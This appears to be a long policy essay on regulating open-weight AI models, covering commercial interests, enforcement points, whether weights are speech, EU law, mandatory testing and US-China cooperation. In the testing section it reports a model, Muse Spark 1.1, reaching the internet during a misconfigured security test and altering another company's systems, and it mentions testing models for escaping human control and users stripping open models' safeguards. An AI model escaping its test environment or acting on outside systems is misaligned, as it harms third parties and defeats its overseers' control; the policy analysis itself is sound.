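### Who gains commercially

Restrictions on open models would benefit closed laboratories by removing cheap competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But their interests are not identical. OpenAI publishes some open models and signed the July industry letter, and a spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". The two companies also backed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic endorsed independent tests every six months, with penalties,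 and OpenAI endorsed a version without them.

Chip makers, cloud companies and hosts gain from open models. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs one. Cloud companies rent out the computers, and hosts such as Melious can offer a new model without paying to train it. Microsoft and Google, which are also cloud companies, gain from closed models too, since Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and Google sells its best models as closed services.

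Nvidia has a separate interest in selling chips to China, which brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers have agreed to add three measures against such sales to the annual defence bill, after a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. Nvidia is one of the main American advocates of open models, so its loss of influence could weaken support for them in Washington, even though the scandal doesn't affect whether the arguments for them are right.

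In Europe, Mistral benefits when governments defend open release and when they encourage public bodies to buy European. A ban on Chinese models would remove some of its toughest competitors but raise costs for customers like Ecosia.

A company's commercial interest is a reason to check its argument, but not to reject it. Anthropic would profit if governments restricted open models, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, shares its worry that nobody can undo a release. Nvidia would profit if every hospital ran its own model, but Hugging Face did need an open model to investigate the attack on its servers. It also helps to notice when companies argue against their own interest, as Amodei did when he opposed a ban on open models.

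### Divisions within each side, and common ground

The American government has no single view. Some officials wanted to restrict open models before the White House decided to leave them out of its tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the government has yet to set detailed standards for either. He has also proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Cairncross's objection to regulation.

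In Europe, the French council distrusts "existential risk" arguments, a position that conflicts with a law requiring developers of the strongest models to assess the danger of losing control. Macron wants both tighter rules on advanced models and more French independence. LB.ua reports that von der Leyen has suggested Europe should not try to win the race to build the most advanced models, while Virkkunen's priority is to speed up the development of European foundation models.

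Washington and Brussels agree on more than the table shows. Both test Chinese models but keep them out of much or all of their own daily work, and both want their own companies to release strong open models. Both see hacking as the most immediate danger and open models as part of the defence. In its July plan, the Commission advises organisations to start using open-source models to find and fix flaws, and Cairncross says open-source AI has a "tremendous role".

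US and EU rules could also move closer together. Clubic notes that the Commission has agreed to relax parts of the AI Act to help European companies compete. Virkkunen expects countries that now resist regulation to change their minds soon, because of the risk of serious incidents.

Lau and colleagues think US states may act faster than Congress, and they report that the November elections left Democrats with 30 of the 50 governorships. Trahan's revised outline of the FRONTIER Act would set federal safety standards for powerful models (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). If Congress passed such standards and applied them to open models too, the largest difference between American and European policy would mostly disappear.

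## Which restrictions could be enforced, and would they be lawful?

If Congress did apply safety standards to open models, the government could enforce them against the developer, the site that offers the model for download, the company that hosts it, or the business that runs it. It could also act through the supply of chips, which all of them need.

| Point | Whom a rule reaches | Whom it misses | What it costs ordinary users |
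|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | The few domestic companies that train frontier models | Foreign developers with no business in the country | Fewer or later domestic open models |
| Download sites | Most companies, students and casual users | People who already have a copy or use a foreign site | The easiest source of models |
| Cloud hosts | Anyone who needs rented machines to run a large model | Owners of their own chips, foreign hosts, users of small models | Higher prices and less choice |
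| Business users | Companies with contracts and reputations to protect | Criminals | Dearer products and more paperwork |
| Chips | Developers planning their next large training run | Models already published | A longer wait for cheap new models |

### Where a rule can act

Only a rule on the developer can take effect while a single organisation still holds the weights. Such a rule has to come close to either allowing release fully or banning it, because the first person to download the weights can pass them to everyone else. The maker of a closed model can instead admit customers gradually. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group, with the government approving access "customer by customer", according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026).

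Even rules on closed models can hurt people they weren't meant to target. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, lost access to Claude Fable 5 under the June export order and sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion made that claim as a litigant after less than two weeks without the model, but a small company could hardly have prepared for the order.

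Governments can easily find the sites that host open models, but they would struggle to use them to stop a model from spreading. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to delete a model. Other copies would survive, as they did when Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5. A fast office connection can download all of Kimi K3 in under four hours, and Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, from China. To stop the spread, an order would therefore have to arrive before the model was first uploaded.

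Cloud hosts matter more for the largest models, which few people can run on their own hardware. Removing K3 from American hosts' catalogues would end most American use. But customers can also rent a bare machine and load the model files themselves, and a cloud company would have to inspect what its customers store to stop them.

The Commerce Department already has a way to act on hosts of Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security, describes two precedents under the department's powers over foreign technology. In June 2024 the department banned antivirus software from one Russian company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The Kaspersky precedent fits open models only loosely, because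 Kaspersky's program had privileged access to its users' systems, whereas weights on an American server send nothing to China. Neither precedent would cover a dangerous model from Meta or Mistral.

Rules on business users do little to prevent misuse, as Amodei pointed out, but they could protect companies from hidden flaws in the code that Chinese models write. Brookings warns that bans on Chinese models would also invite retaliation from other countries.

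Chip controls take effect long before a model is released. The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, both proposed in Congress, would tighten them. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls such controls expensive speed bumps, since they have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, and developers can rent chips abroad. This may understate their effect, as losing overseas computing could reportedly delay Moonshot's next major model by months. Even if the controls only slow development, that is roughly what supporters of delay want, and they slow foreign developers whom a publishing rule can't reach.

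Stout proposes enforcement at a sixth point, the closed laboratories' own services. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can see payments and patterns of use that no regulator can, so he thinks it should do the policing. Better policing would slow distillation and burden honest users little, but it would not stop a developer that trains a dangerous model without distillation.

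### Would only criminals keep a banned model?

The usual objection to a ban is that law-abiding people would obey it while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the model anyway, as the reporter Tony Peng puts it. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break the law. Criminals would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud such as Amazon's, and American law applies to both. A ban would push the model into the underground market where stolen credit cards are sold.

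MacCarthy is right that a ban would have some effect, but the comparisons with guns, music piracy and child abuse images support different conclusions about how much. Someone has to manufacture every gun, whereas one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. Copyright law closed the best-known music-sharing sites but did not end piracy. The law against child abuse images is the most encouraging comparison because nearly every country enforces it, but no country currently treats K3 that way.

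A ban would work best against people with little skill. This matters most in biology, where the fear is that a model will help novices. Someone who can't grow cells may also be unable to find deleted weights, rent machines under a false name and run a model as large as K3. Russia's military hackers could do all of this, so a ban would hardly hinder them. A ban on small models would be less effective even against novices, because anyone who finds the file can run it.

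A ban can't remove the copies that determined people have already saved, so testing a model before release is much more valuable than having the power to ban it afterwards.

### Is a file of weights speech?

Existing American law gives the government little power over a published file. Export rules generally do not cover software that its author has made freely available. The main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, both exceptions originate in the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Congress could remove the exceptions, but the First Amendment would still constrain new restrictions if weights are speech, which lawyers dispute.

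The argument goes back to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued and won, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The first court held that programs are a form of language, like mathematics or musical notation. It included object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which are translated from the source code people write.

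In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that it is still speech even though a computer can run it. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. The ruling therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

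Later courts have protected code less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but that the government may still regulate what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs could communicate ideas between programmers, but upheld a ban on distributing it because it unlocked the DVDs.

The most recent appeals ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), concerns files for printing guns. The judges held that the First Amendment covers code only if the person invoking it shows that the code is used to express something. A court must ask what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss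 Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still describes some gain for technology companies, because the ruling confirmed that code can be speech. Defense Distributed appealed to the Supreme Court in August, and New Jersey filed its reply on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The petition opens with a dispute over which court should have heard the case, so the justices could take it without saying much about code.

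Weights look more like object code than source code because no person writes them and even an expert can't read them. Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, concludes that they are mainly instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that California's vetoed bill would have restricted weights because of what they do, not because of any message they convey.

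The other side has three main arguments. First, researchers exchange weights to study them, and the Second Circuit was willing to treat even object code as speech between programmers. Second, weights could count as scientific data. Third, people use models to write and to find information, so a restriction might violate users' rights even if the weights themselves aren't speech. Rozenshtein answers that most users rely on closed models and don't need the weights, but that answer would be weaker for a newspaper that has to keep its sources off other companies' servers.

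Several groups want to test these arguments. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its argument partly on a right to information. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a university group that publishes a model for other researchers to take apart would have a better case than a company that publishes one for customers to run.

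### What a lawful licence would need

If the courts decide that model weights are speech, the government could still restrict them, but it would have to justify the rule. If the rule is aimed at what a model does, judges usually ask whether it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If it is aimed at particular content, such as instructions for making a virus, the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a well-designed rule could pass either test. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to teach law to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was coming. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with AI risk and favour restriction, so a court may be harder to convince than they are, especially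 about a model escaping human control, which is more speculative than a biological attack.

A flat ban on publishing research would face a much harder test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the standard was "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against an American developer could fail in the same way if a foreign developer published an equivalent model.

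Licences have to meet more modest conditions. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that American courts have required when people need official permission to speak:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- a right to challenge a refusal in court;
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

Courts wouldn't require these safeguards if model weights are not speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, because nobody yet knows how the courts will rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, also told the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor its policies on open models to the First Amendment.

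The government's recent actions would do badly by these standards. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not explain which military uses the two models made possible, and the August testing framework has no public criteria. Legion also argues in its lawsuit that no existing export category covers access to a model over the internet, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Promptness would be a problem too. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose writer worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat unused for months. A licensing office that delayed an American developer in this way would probably lose in court.

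Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a law first. The Supreme Court expects an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, and requiring a licence for every frontier model would surely be such a matter.

### The question under EU law

A European court could review a restriction without first deciding whether weights are speech, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research (Article 13) and the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) as well as expression and information (Article 11). A rule against publishing a commercial model clearly limits at least the freedom to conduct a business. Article 52 allows such limits if they are provided for by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a public aim.

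Most of the argument would therefore be about proportionality. A developer could argue that safety tests, a delay or a warning would have been enough, or that the ban achieved nothing because an equally capable Chinese model was already online. The Commission would have to answer with evidence about the particular model. It has a firmer legal basis than any American agency because the AI Act already lets it restrict or recall a model. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A member state that banned open models by itself would have a different problem, since the Act sets common rules partly to stop countries from dividing the European market.

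### Mandatory testing

Several proposals fall between a ban and no rule. The most important would require safety tests for every model above a certain level of ability, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, or escape human control. Models that failed could not enter the American market, and models that passed could be removed if later tests found a flaw. The testers might be private auditors supervised by CAISI, or an industry body like the one Scott Bessent has proposed, an idea that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shares. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models.

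MacCarthy gives a good reason to treat open and closed models alike. An outside testing company set up a security test wrongly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange if publishing them excused the newer model from testing.

The common objection to testing open models is that users can remove their safeguards, so a test of the original reveals little. People can defeat closed models' safeguards too, as MacCarthy replies, but a closed model's developer can notice and respond. A better answer is to test open models as an attacker would use them, with the safeguards off and some extra training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An open model would then fail in some cases where an equally capable closed one passed, because the closed one's filters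 would still be working. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic, which supports mandatory tests, of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Strict testing would indeed amount to a ban on open models with dangerous abilities until developers find safeguards that survive modification. Testing other open models would take some weeks and some money.

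Mandatory testing would reduce severe risk more than the other proposals would, if the tests come before publication. It would bind foreign developers only if they wanted American customers, as Moonshot does. It would not affect most small developers, because few can train a model near the frontier.

Regulators can't measure a model's ability without testing it, though, so they need another way to choose which models to test. A House bill on reporting AI incidents uses a threshold of this kind, which thezvi calls "tricky but in theory great". Regulators could give a short, cheap screening test to any model that took a lot of computing to train, and the full examination only to those that score near the frontier. The law would also have to say whether a three-person company that fine-tunes K3 counts as a frontier developer. If it did, the rule would be too heavy a burden for the kind of business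 that open models help. The EU avoids this by exempting small modifications.

### Tiered release, antitrust and hosts

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which most models would stay freely downloadable. For the riskiest useful models, they suggest giving the weights only to researchers whose identity and purpose have been verified, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox on the developer's computers, without receiving the weights.

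Tiered release keeps some of the scientific benefit that a ban would lose, but verified access works only if nobody leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. A sandbox is safer, though it would not have helped Hugging Face, which had to keep stolen credentials on its own machines. Tiered release reduces severe risk if developers follow it, and it spares small developers whose models aren't dangerous. It doesn't bind foreign developers unless a law backs it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and most of the world would then have no access to those models.

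The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, proposes granting this protection on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk test.

This would encourage openness more than restrict it. It would reduce severe risk only through the tests, and a promised release date would put pressure on the testers. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers but might take users from them. That may require looser licences as well as better models, since 81% of large Chinese open models have very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Small developers would have no new duties, but a start-up that relies on selling services around its own open model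 might struggle against free models from OpenAI or Google. The Manhattan Institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' own business, and that the range in which all three are possible is narrow.

Governments could also require hosts to disclose which models they run and what tests those models have passed, or to pay for damage if they offer an unsafe one. Customers currently get little of this information. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the open Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that labelling Chinese models would mean nothing without public test results. It predicts that voluntary standards will become binding through contracts, as happened with the government's guidance on protecting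 sensitive information, which defence contractors must now follow.

Liability gives hosts a reason to watch for misuse, and unlike the developer of an open model, a host can see what its customers do. It also affects foreign developers indirectly, because a cautious host would ask Moonshot for test results before offering K3. Liability for hosts doesn't affect people who run models themselves, so it would reduce severe risk mostly from models too large to run that way. Strict liability could also end the competition among hosts that keeps open models cheap, because a ten-person company may not be able to insure itself against a large claim as Amazon can.

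### Why testing needs China

According to MacCarthy, the main problem is that American law is hard to enforce against companies abroad, and most of the strongest open models are Chinese. He thinks Washington should make testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. He argues that Washington removed one reason for China to negotiate when it left open models out of its framework.

There are some signs that China might agree to common tests. It already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the Chinese public, but those checks mainly cover political content. Özcan and colleagues found that the Chinese rules focused less on the special dangers of advanced models. Just Security writes that Chinese officials and researchers are increasingly concerned about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, though their safety work lags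 behind America's. China's draft export rules would also give it a legal way to hold back a model that failed a test.

The American and Chinese governments planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. Just Security hoped they would discuss a neutral international agency whose test results every government would accept. MacCarthy would start with narrow technical problems, and notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. For now, the United States shares its testing methods with nine other governments, not including China, and it tested K3 jointly with Britain.

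Common tests would be easier to verify for open models than for closed ones, because either government could download the published weights, repeat the tests and check whether the other had reported its results honestly. But it could do this only once the model was public, so the penalty for cheating would have to fall on the developer's next model or on its access to the other country's cloud companies and customers.
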